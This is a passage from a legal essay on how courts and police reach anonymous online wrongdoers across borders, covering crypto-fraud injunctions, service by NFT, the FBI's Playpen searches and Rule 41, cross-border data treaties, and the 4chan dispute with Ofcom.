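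The location of a loss therefore matters a great deal. In *CMOC v Persons Unknown* (2018), fraudsters broke into an English company's email and sent its bank false payment instructions. The company lost ordinary money, and it was not difficult to place that loss in England. The case is better known for the worldwide freezing order that the court made against people it could not name.

Cryptocurrency is harder to locate, because a coin is an entry in a ledger copied onto computers all over the world. In *Fetch.ai v Persons Unknown* (2021), someone had got into a company's accounts at the exchange Binance and sold its holdings to others for far less than they were worth. The High Court followed an earlier decision and treated the coins as located where their owner was domiciled. The company was English, so the coins and the loss were in England. Another judge later preferred the owner's residence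 to its domicile, but under either test the coins are located where the victim is. This helps the victim when the thief's location is unknown, and it makes a rule about property work rather like one about the victim's nationality.

Since October 2022 the English list of jurisdictional grounds has also included one that lets a claimant demand information from a company abroad, such as an exchange, to identify the person she wants to sue.

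English judges disagree about whose assets they can keep frozen after judgment in such a case. HSF Kramer's *Mooij summary judgment against persons unknown* describes a claim by a man who lost bitcoin and €330,000 to a fake investment scheme. After giving judgment, the court kept the freezing orders in place against all the alleged wrongdoers. In an earlier case, *Boonyaem*, the judge had kept them only against unidentified people who still held the stolen assets, although this might leave some of the fraudsters free to spend their own money.

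### Delivering the papers

A court cannot normally bind someone who has had no chance to hear of the case. In the United States, the method of service must be reasonably likely, in the circumstances, to bring the case to the defendant's attention. For people who are missing or unknown, the Supreme Court accepted in 1950 that even "a probably futile means of notification" can be enough. Judges have allowed service by email for more than twenty years. More recently they have allowed service by non-fungible token (NFT), a unique item on a blockchain that the plaintiff sends to the defendant's wallet, usually with a link to the court papers.

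In *LCX AG v. Doe* (2022), a New York Supreme Court judge examined whether a token had properly notified 25 unnamed defendants. Hackers had taken about $8 million from LCX, a Liechtenstein exchange, which traced about $1.3 million of it (Akin Gump, *When Airdrop?*). In 2023, Judge Beth Bloom, a federal judge in Florida, went further and gave Rangan Bandyopadhyay a default judgment against unidentified hackers for the $971,291 in digital currency he had lost from his wallet (Dissent, 2023, *Plaintiff Gets Default Judgment Against Hackers After Serving Court Papers via NFT*).

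Notice by token is more likely to reach a thief than an advertisement in a law journal, because he has a reason to look at his wallet. But he may distrust it, since criminals also send strangers tokens with links. In the email case, in the Northern District of California, Judge Lee ordered the plaintiff to add a message explaining that the token was a genuine court document. She also found it "immaterial" for service whether the defendants were in the United States or abroad, since the rules for both led to the same standard. Service is one of the few parts of a case where the operator's unknown location may make no difference. Jurisdiction also requires a sufficient relationship between the defendant and the place, so service alone does not establish it.

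Defendants do sometimes answer. In December 2021 Google obtained an emergency order in New York against the alleged operators of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. It had named two men, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, who did not respond, so the court clerk recorded a default. They then appeared and argued that Google had not served them and that the court had no jurisdiction over them, and Judge Denise Cote set the default aside. SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against "Botnet" Operators* reports that she later entered a default judgment because they had failed to cooperate with discovery, the demands for evidence they had exposed themselves to by contesting jurisdiction.

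The unnamed defendants in the New York token case appeared through lawyers and asked the judge to dismiss the claim. The court ordered the lawyers to identify their clients, according to Baker McKenzie's *Court orders service through cryptocurrency token and directs counsel to disclose identity* (2022).

### What the judgment is good for

A default judgment for $971,291 is hard to collect from an anonymous debtor, who has no known property to seize. A foreign court asked to enforce it would also usually check, by its own standards, whether the first court had jurisdiction and whether the defendant had fair notice. The judgment is mainly useful against intermediaries, because they can be identified and located and have something to lose.

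An American injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knows of it and acts in concert with the defendant. A registry that keeps a fraudster's domain name working may fit that description, though a neutral company can dispute it. Courts also rely on the All Writs Act, which lets them make the orders needed to give effect to their decisions. These orders can require a registry to transfer a domain name, a host to disconnect a server, or an exchange to freeze a wallet. Microsoft won a permanent injunction of this kind in Virginia against two unnamed defendants. Such an injunction can take effect without anyone learning who the defendants are, provided the court has jurisdiction over the registry or exchange.

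Even a weak claim to jurisdiction can have large practical effects. If the D.C. Circuit is right that personal jurisdiction is the defendant's own defence to raise or give up, a registry has little reason to raise it on behalf of someone it doesn't know.

### Assuming jurisdiction in order to find out

The reasoning in these cases is circular because a court often has to assume that it has jurisdiction over the defendant to find out whether it does.

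Judges justify this partly by what they are ordering. A subpoena to an exchange compels the exchange, over which the court's power may be clear, and leaves the question of jurisdiction over the defendant for later. They also think that people should not gain by hiding. In the bin Laden case, the trial judge demanded more proof because the defendants were absent, but the D.C. Circuit thought their absence called for more flexibility, since it kept the plaintiffs from evidence they needed. It accepted a basic showing drawn from the complaint and supporting documents. The result is also provisional, because a defendant can ask the court to set a default judgment aside, or ignore the case and challenge jurisdiction when the plaintiff tries to enforce the judgment elsewhere.

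The last justification works for money and internet addresses, which a court can give back, but not for names. Once an internet provider has told the plaintiff who a subscriber is, a later ruling that the court had no jurisdiction cannot undo the disclosure. AF Holdings wanted little more than the names, since it could demand settlements without ever proving that a court in Washington could hear the cases. The person behind the account may also be innocent, like the customer in Case A whose credentials the operator stole. The stricter approach of the Northern District of California in the fake-exchange case is therefore easier to defend for subpoenas than for freezing orders, although it leaves some genuine victims with nothing.

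The woman in Sydney can avoid part of the circle. Australian courts, like English ones, can allow service abroad when a claimant has suffered damage at home, so she can start her case in Australia without knowing where the operator is. A separate American statute lets people involved in foreign cases ask a federal court for evidence from companies in its district. The judge then needs jurisdiction only over the company and does not have to decide whether any American court could try the operator.

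In Case A she could use that statute to ask for the AI company's logs. In Case B she depends on what the website's host knows. If the host has a working email address for the person who uploaded the pictures, an Australian judge could let her serve the claim by email and eventually give judgment against the uploader, who might be in Australia or abroad.

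## May a state search a computer when nobody knows which country it is in?

Suppose the website's host gives Australian detectives the uploader's email address. They could send him a link that, if he opened it, would make his computer report its network address to them. They would learn which country the computer was in only after searching it. If it were in Brisbane, this would be an ordinary search, which an Australian judge can authorise. If it were in Hanoi, Australian police would have used their powers inside Vietnam without permission, which even the *Lotus* majority thought unlawful.

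Not knowing where a computer is creates a harder problem for police than for judges, because a search, unlike a court judgment, cannot be undone. Cybercrime specialists call the problem "loss of location". It also arises when police know who a suspect is but not which country holds his files, because a cloud company has split them between data centres.

### One warrant and 120 countries

American judges first faced this question over the borders between the country's 94 federal judicial districts. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally let a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge who handles many warrants, authorise searches only in the judge's own district. In 2013 the Justice Department asked Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge in Texas, to let it search a computer that someone had apparently used for fraud and that might have been anywhere. The department wanted,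 among other things, the computer's browsing history and photographs taken with its built-in camera. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) recounts that Smith refused because none of the rule's exceptions covered an unknown place and the government could not explain how it would find the right machine without searching innocent people's.

By contrast, a magistrate judge in Colorado let the FBI send a suspect a link that year that would install software on his computer. The FBI wanted to identify the suspect, who was threatening to bomb universities and airports across the United States. The software reported two network addresses, which suggested that he was in Tehran.

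The largest test of the old rule came in 2015, when the FBI took over Playpen, a website that distributed child abuse images. People could visit it only through Tor, software that hides a visitor's address from a site by passing the connection through several volunteers' computers. After arresting the administrator, the FBI ran the site from a government server in Virginia for 13 days. A magistrate judge there signed a warrant for software that made visitors' computers send back their network addresses and a few other identifying details. Investigators got the names behind the American addresses from internet providers, then obtained ordinary warrants to search people's homes.

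Motherboard's *FBI Hacked Over 8000 Computers in 120 Countries Based on One Warrant* (2016) took its figures from a court hearing transcript. A little over 1,000 of the addresses belonged to people thought to be in the United States, so about seven in eight of the computers were probably abroad. The Daily Beast's *The FBI Blindly Hacked Computers in Russia, China and Iran* took the countries in its headline from a later court record. According to Silicon UK's *FBI ‘Hacked 8,700 Users’ In Tor Sting*, a defence lawyer put the total at about 8,700 computers, leading to at least 1,152 investigations and about 214 arrests.

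The court cases that followed were about searches in places like Alabama and Massachusetts. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Taylor* (2019), the government argued that its software was a tracking device, for which the old rule made an exception. The judges rejected this because the software sent the FBI identifying details but, unlike a tracker on a car, no location. Investigators still had to look up the IP address to find the computer. The court held that the magistrate judge had exceeded her powers, so the warrant was void from the start and the searches violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches.

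The defendants still lost, because American courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and the Eleventh Circuit blamed the mistake on the magistrate judge. The officers had explained how the software worked and relied on the warrant she gave them. A dissenting judge thought they had misled her. The front of the application listed the property to be searched as being in Virginia, and the words "wherever located" first appeared on page 29 of a 31-page affidavit. In 2013 the Justice Department had also proposed changing the rule, which suggested to the dissenter that it knew the existing one did not allow such searches.

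By November 2016, according to Motherboard, fourteen rulings had found that the warrant broke the rule, and four courts had thrown out the evidence. On appeal, the First Circuit reversed an order suppressing the evidence against Alex Levin, a Massachusetts man, and noted that the Eighth and Tenth Circuits had reversed similar orders. With the Alabama case, all eleven appeals courts to rule on the issue had let prosecutors use the evidence, though for varying reasons. Their rulings concerned a judge's powers within the United States and did not settle whether the FBI had wronged any of the other countries.

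### What the new rule allows

An amendment to Rule 41 took effect on 1 December 2016, after bills by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ted Poe to stop it had failed. Coppage, in *The New Rule 41*, describes it as removing the limits on venue in two narrow situations. Under Rule 41(b)(6), a magistrate judge can authorise a remote search outside the district if someone has concealed the location of the device or data "through technological means". The judge can also do so in certain hacking investigations when the damaged computers are in five or more districts, as they usually are with a botnet. In both situations, the judge must sit in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred.

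That last condition is easy to meet. In the Playpen case the FBI itself had moved the site to Virginia, and critics of the amendment warned that investigators would shop for a friendly court. Otherwise the rule changes less than its critics feared. Investigators must still show probable cause and describe what they want to search precisely enough to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. Judge Smith's other objection in Texas had been about the precision of that description.

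The rule also does not give an American judge authority over a computer in another country. When nobody knows where a computer is, investigators get a warrant in case it turns out to be in the United States. If it turns out to be in Iran, Iranian law would not recognise the warrant, and American law does not require one to search a foreigner's computer abroad.

It is less clear how much proof of concealment a judge will want. *Search and Seizure and the Fourth Amendment*, a paper on policing the dark web, points out that anyone visiting a site like Playpen must be using Tor or something similar. But on an average day only about 7.8 per cent of Tor users in liberal democracies visit such hidden sites, and the rest browse the ordinary web. Police can often tell that these other users are on Tor, because the addresses where Tor traffic leaves the network are mostly public, although the lists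 go out of date.

This could matter for the woman in Sydney. If the host's records show the uploader came through a known Tor address, that is good evidence of concealment. An American magistrate judge would still need some related activity in the district. In Case A the misuse of an American company's service should be enough. In Case B there may be no such activity unless the website's host is American.

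### The argument over foreign soil

The law professor Ghappour (2017), in *Searching Places Unknown*, predicted that hacking on the dark web might bring the "greatest extraterritorial expansion of enforcement jurisdiction in U.S. law enforcement history". He argued that American police will inevitably search computers in other countries because the technology hides where a suspect is. The Playpen figures support him on this point. Such searches might offend other governments, break the customary ban on enforcement abroad and expose American agents to prosecution there. His main objection was that American law left the decision to rank-and-file officers, and he wanted officials responsible for foreign policy to make it.

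In 2002, Russia brought charges against FBI agents who had used a suspect's username and password to reach an account on a server in Russia. They did so during the investigation that caught Aleksey Ivanov, the hacker who had threatened the Connecticut company.

In reply, the law professors Kerr and Murphy, in *Government Hacking to Light the Dark Web*, doubted that the problem was serious. The Russian case had not involved anonymising software, and they knew of no foreign government that had complained about the Playpen searches. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had worked with the Americans on that investigation. When Australian police hacked visitors to a similar site, The Love Zone, including some in the United States, American prosecutors responded by charging Americans whom the Australians had found. Kerr and Murphy also pointed out that officers do not act alone, since a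 judge reviews the warrant application, and an FBI agent testified that several levels of management had discussed the Playpen software.

Kerr and Murphy's legal argument starts from customary international law, which grows out of what states do, or tolerate, in the belief that it is lawful. The usual statement of the ban on enforcement abroad, in the Restatement of 1987, predates the web, and all its examples involve officers physically entering another country. The rule also depends on police being able to ask that country for consent first. They cannot do so when a suspect has hidden his location, and if the ban still applied, every government might want the search done while none was allowed to do it. Kerr and Murphy think states accept a search whose purpose is to find out whose consent is needed.

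The argument from other governments' silence is less convincing. Kerr and Murphy relied on an early count of just over 1,000 searched computers. According to The Daily Beast, the FBI had kept quiet about the searches in Russia, Iran and China. A government's silence does not show that it tolerates searches it has not heard about. Privacy International's *We Need Stronger Regulations Regarding U.S. Law Enforcement Hacking of Devices Abroad* accepted that there was no publicly known diplomatic dispute over the searches, but suggested that countries were reluctant to object in child abuse cases. Privacy International expected conflicts to become more likely as the FBI used hacking for other crimes.

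Kerr and Murphy partly concede this in a footnote. They attribute much of the cooperation to countries having similar laws on child abuse images, and they expect more opposition to searches over conduct that is not a crime everywhere. Sexual deepfakes of adults are not a crime everywhere, and this is even more true of satirical deepfakes of ministers. If a minister's government hacked the computer of a satirist in another country, that country would have good reason to object, however well the satirist had hidden their location.

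### What police owe to a state they cannot identify

Lubin (2022), in *The Prohibition on Extraterritorial Enforcement Jurisdiction in the Datasphere*, asks whether the rule against police kidnapping suspects abroad should apply in the same way to copying data. He accepts that the usual answer is yes, and that reading files on a server in another state without its consent violates that state's territory. In a United Nations cybercrime survey published in 2013, about two thirds of the 47 governments that responded thought foreign police should not have access to computers on their territory without a formal process, such as mutual legal assistance. The rest thought such access could be permissible, for reasons that included the impossibility of knowing which country the data was in.

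Governments also break the consent rule they claim to accept. In 2019 the Netherlands stated that cross-border investigation traditionally violates sovereignty unless the other country agrees. Earlier in the decade, its police had attacked a foreign botnet and a server hidden behind Tor without asking the countries concerned for help. The journal article *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020) reports that Australian police need a foreign government's consent to reach data held abroad, even from a device they have already seized. Such a rule is easiest to apply when police know that the data is abroad, which they do not know in Case B.

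Comity, the respect that states owe one another's laws and interests, includes duties to cooperate, consult and negotiate. Lubin argues that police can owe these duties only to an identifiable state, since they cannot consult an unknown one. He quotes Stephen Allen, who disagrees and thinks that police should do nothing when they are unsure where data is. Allen admits that this puts territory ahead of a state's duty to enforce its own criminal law, and Lubin doubts that many voters would accept this in a serious case.

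As a compromise, Lubin suggests treating a country that lets people use Tor as consenting when foreign police unmask someone who abuses it to commit a serious crime. The consent would cover only identification, so once police knew where the suspect was, the usual duties to ask and cooperate would apply. That limit is sensible, but the consent is a fiction. China tries to block Tor, so it would not have consented under this theory, yet the Playpen software reached computers there.

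Some scholars would go further. Mireille Hildebrandt would accept a general jurisdiction to enforce in cyberspace, and Dan Svantesson proposes a separate category of "investigative jurisdiction", which is less intrusive than arrest. Lubin prefers a temporary test that weighs many factors, including how serious the intrusion is and where the data has its "center of gravity". He imagines German police lawfully monitoring a suspect's phone when the suspect drives from Aachen to Maastricht for the weekend. It seems odd to say that the police have invaded the Netherlands because the phone used a Dutch network for three days.

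This test tends to favour the searching state when the operator is anonymous. Lubin's factors include the data owner's nationality and location, the company that holds the data, the place where the harm occurred and the territory of the investigating police. In Case B the detectives know only the last two, and both are in Australia. A court that weighed the known factors would find the centre of gravity in Sydney because the other factors were unknown.

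A narrower rule would avoid this by letting police who do not know where a computer is search it only for information that reveals its location. The rule would largely have allowed the FBI's Playpen software, which collected a network address and a few identifying details. It would have ruled out the Texas application, which sought browsing history and use of the computer's camera. Kerr and Murphy's best argument, that police must find out which country to ask before they can ask it, justifies a search for location but not the wider Texas search. Under this rule, an Australian detective would still risk prosecution if the computer were in a country that treated even a search for its location as a crime.

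### Treaties and lost locations

Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty provision on searching across borders, lets police in one member state look at publicly available data wherever it is stored. They can also obtain data stored in another member state if someone with lawful authority to disclose it consents voluntarily. For example, the owner of an email account can let foreign police read it without anyone asking the government of the country where the server is. Russia refused to join the convention largely because of this provision, since it lets a private person give consent that Russia thinks only the state can give.

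Neither part of Article 32 helps police much against a hidden operator. Australian detectives can study the website, because it is public, but the operator will not agree to a search of his computer. The consent provision also covers only data in another member state, so police who do not know where the data is cannot tell whether the provision applies.

The Cybercrime Convention Committee, made up of the treaty's members, has studied this gap but not resolved it. In 2012, a group reporting to the committee concluded that police cannot apply the principle of territoriality when they are unsure where the data is, and called for a "paradigm shift". In a 2014 guidance note, the committee left each state to judge such searches in light of its own law, international law and its relations with other countries. A second group, on evidence in the cloud, warned in 2016 that governments were increasingly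 acting alone because there was no international solution, putting relations between states and individual rights at risk.

This work produced the Second Additional Protocol to the convention, which opened for signature in May 2022. It mostly speeds up getting evidence from companies. Police in one member state will be able to ask a provider in another directly for a subscriber's details, or ask a domain registrar who registered a website. The drafters also discussed cross-border searches and undercover work online, but decided that these needed more time and perhaps a separate treaty, so the protocol does not answer the question in the Playpen case. Lubin expected it to take effect in 2022, but it needs five ratifications, and by the end of 2024 only Serbia and Japan had ratified it.

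### Asking the company instead

A government can often avoid the question of where data is by ordering a company under its jurisdiction to hand the data over. In the best-known dispute, American investigators served a warrant on Microsoft for emails stored on a server in Ireland. Microsoft argued that carrying out the warrant would be a search in Ireland. The government answered that Microsoft, an American company, could retrieve the emails from within the United States.

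Congress settled the matter by passing the CLOUD Act in 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule on it. The Act requires communications and cloud companies subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. It covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, which seems to include companies that host AI models. A company can object in some cases where disclosure would break another country's law, but mainly if that country has an agreement with the United States.

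Those agreements also work in the other direction. Australia's, which took effect in January 2024, lets Australian authorities send orders about serious crimes straight to American providers. Sharing a sexual deepfake qualifies, because Australian law punishes it with up to six years in prison. In Case A the detectives could therefore ask the AI company for the prompts and the network address without waiting for mutual legal assistance. That might save the evidence if the company deletes its logs after a month.

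Under the agreement, Australian authorities may not intentionally target Americans or people in the United States. At the start of Case A, they cannot tell whether the hidden operator is in either group. They can probably begin anyway, because the agreement prohibits only intentional targeting. If the records then pointed to a flat in Chicago, the authorities would presumably have to go back to the slower route of asking the American government for help.

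The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets a prosecutor or judge in one member state order a provider established or represented in another to produce data, wherever the data is. The provider must normally comply within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Foreign companies that offer covered services in the Union must appoint someone there to receive these orders. In any criminal case, authorities can ask for information that identifies a user, but to get the contents of messages they generally need an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, or one of certain online crimes. They can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days while they prepare a request.

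It is unclear how far the regulation covers AI models. It covers communications and domain-name services, but it applies to other services that store or process data for users only if storage is a defining part of what they offer. A chatbot that keeps a user's conversations may qualify, while an image generator that returns a picture and keeps only security logs may not. If the victim in Case A were in Lyon, French investigators might have to argue this point before they could see any logs.

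Orders to companies succeed because they depend on where the company does business, which is public. But they produce only the information the company has, and in Case A that may lead only to a relay. The investigators then have to ask whoever runs the relay, and if that person is out of reach or keeps no records, they still do not know which computer they are looking for or which country it is in.

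### The operator's own machine

In Case B, no order can produce the prompts, because they only ever existed on the operator's computer. The CLOUD Act and the e-Evidence Regulation can reach companies that may hold other evidence. The website's host may have records of when the pictures were uploaded and from what IP address. If the operator charged for them or demanded money from the woman, a payment company or cryptocurrency exchange may have records of where it went. Download records for a popular model are unlikely to help. The woman has the pictures and any messages the operator sent her.

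These records matter partly because police need some contact with the operator before they can search his computer remotely. The FBI could identify Playpen's visitors because it controlled a site they kept returning to. In the Colorado investigation, the FBI could send the suspect a link, and he opened it. If the Sydney operator uploads the pictures once, never returns and does not read his email, detectives have no way to get their software onto his computer, even if the law allows the search.

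Suppose he does open the link, and the address turns out to belong to an internet provider in Vietnam. Australia then knows whom to ask for consent, and under the narrower rule its police have to stop searching. The model, the prompts and the unpublished pictures are probably still on his laptop. Reading them remotely would be the kind of search Vietnam could most reasonably object to, and the Vietnamese police would have to agree to seize the laptop.

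## Does reaching operators abroad wrong other states?

Comity is partly a matter of self-interest. The Vietnamese police do not have to seize the laptop just because Australia asks, and they may be less willing to if Australia has a habit of punishing people in Vietnam for things that Vietnamese law allows.

Critics of the effects doctrine think it neglects comity and can put people under contradictory orders. *4chan refuses to pay UK Online Safety Act fines* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies to warn that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government might break American law. He referred to the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. The recipients included Amazon and Cloudflare, two of the intermediaries in Microsoft's Virginia case. If Ferguson is right, such companies might risk penalties in Britain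 for leaving an AI-made picture online and in the United States for taking it down.

The critics also fear that the country with the strictest law will decide what everyone sees. Suppose a government orders a platform to delete the satirical deepfake of its foreign minister. If the platform applies one set of rules to all its users, people in other countries lose a video that their own parliaments chose to allow. The Australian law professor Svantesson, in *AI and Private International Law*, calls such consequences "spillover effects". He uses "hyper regulation" for the worst version, in which someone is subject to so many laws that they cannot obey them all, yet faces a real risk that some state will enforce some of them.

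Other governments may also retaliate. A bill in the US Congress, the *No Censors on our Shores Act of 2025*, would keep out or deport foreign officials who took part in censoring Americans, and a House committee sent it to the full House in April 2026. Wyoming legislators are drafting a bill that would forbid state officials to help with some foreign requests for evidence, according to Byrne's *U.S. Web Censorship Shield Law Tracker* (2026). Such refusals would do the most harm when the operator is unknown, because investigators then depend on records in other countries. A government that angers the United States over a satirical video may later need American help with a fraud case.

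### From "true conflict" to "genuine connection"

American courts have given these complaints very different weight over time. The Restatement (Third) of 1987 gave them substantial weight. Under its rules, a state should not apply its law where doing so would be unreasonable, even if it had a link to the conduct. The Restatement listed eight factors for judges to weigh, including the person's nationality and residence, the importance of the regulation, people's justified expectations and the interest of other states. If two states gave contradictory orders, the one whose interest was clearly smaller should defer. The Restatement described the reasonableness requirement as a rule of international law.

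The U.S. Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). Nineteen American states accused insurers, including reinsurers in London, of conspiring to restrict the liability cover that American businesses could buy. The reinsurers replied that they had acted in London, under a regulatory system set up by Parliament that allowed their conduct. Justice Souter, writing for five justices on this point, held that American antitrust law applied because the reinsurers had intended and produced a substantial effect in the United States. Comity was no obstacle because there was no "true conflict" between the two countries' laws. British law permitted the agreement but did not require it, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both.

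Justice Scalia, writing for the other four justices, called this "breathtakingly broad". He found that nearly all of the Restatement's factors pointed to Britain. The defendants were British, they had acted mostly in Britain, and Britain regulated them heavily.

The true-conflict test gives individuals almost no protection. No country requires anyone to make a satirical deepfake, so a satirist whose own constitution protects the video could always comply with both countries' laws by not making it. The test is more useful to companies, because one country may forbid them to hand over logs that another demands.

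*F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004) arose from a worldwide conspiracy to fix vitamin prices. Distributors in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued in the United States over the prices they had paid elsewhere. Governments including Germany, Canada and Japan objected. They offered leniency to cartel members who confessed, and feared that nobody would confess if doing so led to American lawsuits for triple damages. Justice Breyer asked why American law should replace another country's decision about how to protect its own customers. The Court assumed that the foreign harm was independent of the harm in the United States, and read the antitrust statute as not covering it.

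The distributors had proposed that judges weigh comity case by case, but Breyer thought this "too complex to prove workable". He instead presumed that Congress does not mean an ambiguous statute to interfere unreasonably with other countries. The same reasoning suggests that, for the fake bank video, Germany should deal with the losses in Germany and leave Japan to decide how to protect people in Japan.

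The Restatement (Fourth), whose volume on jurisdiction came out in 2018, follows *Empagran* more than it follows the Restatement (Third). It says that international law requires only a "genuine connection" between a state and whatever it regulates, and that a substantial effect on the state's territory is one such connection. It keeps reasonableness as a guide to reading statutes. A judge can use it to decide that Congress did not mean a law to reach certain conduct abroad, but cannot refuse to apply a law that plainly reaches that conduct.

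This change makes jurisdiction much easier to establish while the operator is hidden. The older list included where he lived, his nationality and what he could reasonably have expected, and nobody knows any of that on the first day. The woman lives in Sydney and the pictures harmed her there, which is enough for a genuine connection. But the test does not rank the dozens of states that would have such a connection to the fake bank video.

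### 4chan and the British regulator

The best recent example of the comity problem is 4chan, a website where people post without opening accounts. It has about 20 million visitors a month, about 1.4 million of them in the United Kingdom, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*. The company behind it is in Delaware and has no office or equipment abroad. Someone who made sexual deepfakes with AI could post them on such a site without leaving a name, so a government that cannot find that person may pursue the site instead.

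Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires websites to assess the risk from illegal content and keep children away from pornography. According to Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act*, Ofcom holds that a service with British users, or one that targets the British market, must comply wherever it is based. In March 2025 Ofcom decided that 4chan had enough British users for the Act to apply, and began emailing the company demands for its risk assessment and its worldwide revenue figures.

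4chan did not supply what Ofcom had requested, so Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, plus a daily penalty that eventually came to £6,000. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, responded by mocking the fine. In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000: £450,000 for failing to check visitors' ages, £50,000 over its risk assessment and £20,000 over its terms of service. These figures come from Curcio (2026), *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*.

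By then 4chan and the company that runs Kiwi Farms, another American forum, had already sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C., on 27 August 2025. They asked the court to rule that Ofcom's demands had no force in the United States and to bar Ofcom from enforcing them there. They relied on the constitutional rights to free speech, due process and freedom from unreasonable searches, and on Section 230, the American statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

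They also objected to service by email, arguing that Ofcom should have used the mutual legal assistance treaty between the two countries. An American objection to email alone is rather weak, since American judges let plaintiffs email court papers to fraudsters in other countries. 4chan had a stronger objection to the emails' contents, because Ofcom was ordering a company in the United States to produce documents or pay a penalty, which resembles an investigation more than notice of a lawsuit. But nobody from Ofcom entered the United States or seized anything there, and the penalty was a debt under British law that a company with no British assets could ignore.

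Ofcom replied that it was part of the British state and therefore immune from suit. It also invoked comity, arguing that American judges should let the British system, including its appeal tribunal, deal with the matter. Each side could accuse the other of asking one country's institutions to control another's. Ofcom suspended its inquiry into Kiwi Farms after the forum blocked British visitors.

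Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. American law generally gives foreign governments and their agencies immunity, except for commercial activity. The forums argued that Ofcom fell within this exception because it charges platforms fees, and because only private parties may lawfully moderate content in the United States. Contreras held that Ofcom had been regulating, not doing business. He wrote that the forums had failed because they wanted to use the courts as "a sword against Ofcom" rather than to defend themselves.

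Contreras did not decide whether the demands violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, but he observed that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. He cited a 1995 decision in which the same court had rejected a British libel judgment. He added that American courts need not enforce foreign penal judgments even if they are compatible with the Constitution. Byrne's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) quotes these remarks at length, though Byrne has an obvious interest in making them seem important.

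These remarks do not bind other judges, but Ofcom would find the one about penal judgments hard to overcome, because a fine payable to a regulator looks like a punishment whatever it is for. In October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that the regulator might at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money if foreign courts stood in the way. Only two of Ofcom's eleven fines under the Act had been paid, according to *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026).

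Dawes accepted that Ofcom may be unable to collect the fine in the United States, but she did not concede that 4chan is outside British law. Byrne therefore goes too far in treating her evidence as a surrender. He accepts, however, that Britain has the sovereign right to block the site at home. Both sides thus seem to agree that Britain can do two things without American help: impose the fine, even if it cannot collect it, and block the site for British users.

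Not every state that acts across a border by computer is immune from being sued there. Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026) reports that on 27 July 2026 the UK Supreme Court let two Bahraini activists living in Britain sue Bahrain, which they accuse of infecting their laptops with spyware and causing them psychiatric injury. The court decided by three to two that Bahrain was not immune, and the dissenting judges thought the result contrary to international law. The ruling should worry police who send tracking software to a computer in an unknown place, because if the computer is in England and the wrong person is using it, their government might have to defend a claim there.

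### The bills to block foreign orders

Members of Congress want to give Americans the legal weapon that Contreras refused them. On 27 August 2026 Michael Rulli, an Ohio Republican, introduced the Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion (GRANITE) Act. Reason's *Foreign regulators are trying to censor Americans online* (2026) traces the idea to a draft that Byrne published on his blog. The bill would forbid American courts to enforce foreign judgments, fines or demands based on a "foreign censorship law". R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) explains that the term covers measures that restrict speech, or force disclosures that discourage it, in ways the First Amendment would not allow in the United States.

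The GRANITE Act would also remove foreign states' immunity in such cases, the obstacle that defeated 4chan. An American could then sue a foreign regulator, but could obtain only a declaration that its order is unenforceable. R Street, which supports the bill, approves of this limit, contrasting it with the Wyoming version, which offered at least $1 million for each violation and so might have encouraged people to sue for profit.

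Warren Davidson, another Ohio Republican, introduced a tougher bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, on 8 September. Besides blocking enforcement in the courts, it would forbid American officials to help investigate breaches of such a foreign law and forbid extradition for them (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, 2026). The right to sue would include damages, according to Byrne's *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act* (2026).

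Neither bill has become law. The GRANITE Act went to the House Judiciary Committee and has a companion in the Senate. It was still a proposal on 18 November, when Inserra (2026) argued for it in *The GRANITE Act*, a post on the Cato Institute's blog. FastDemocracy's tracking page for the HOMEFRONT Act, *HR 10309* (2026), lists no action after the bill's referral to the same committee.

Whether American companies and officials would help identify an anonymous operator would depend largely on what the operator had made. They would have good grounds to refuse if a foreign government wanted to know who posted the satirical deepfake. Fraud and hacking are crimes in the United States too, and the First Amendment does not protect them. Sexual deepfakes of real people are also mostly outside the bills' purpose. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish them without consent,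 and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The difficult cases would come from countries whose deepfake laws punish satire and sexual images in the same clause, because an American official might refuse requests about either.

An operator could not easily use the bills himself. They protect Americans, so he would have to come forward and show that he was American.

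They would not protect every company either. Alexandersson (2026), in *GRANITE ACT*, a post on a Swedish internet-rights site, points out that most big platforms have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland. The European Union can enforce its decisions against those subsidiaries whatever an American court rules. 4chan can refuse because everything it owns is in the United States, which may also be why its refusal was so unusual. According to the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, Ofcom confirmed in April 2026 that it had sent 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses, and almost all the recipients quietly complied.

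### Removing a page everywhere

British regulators asked 4chan to protect users in Britain. Some courts have gone further and ordered intermediaries to remove material for users everywhere, including in countries where it may be lawful.

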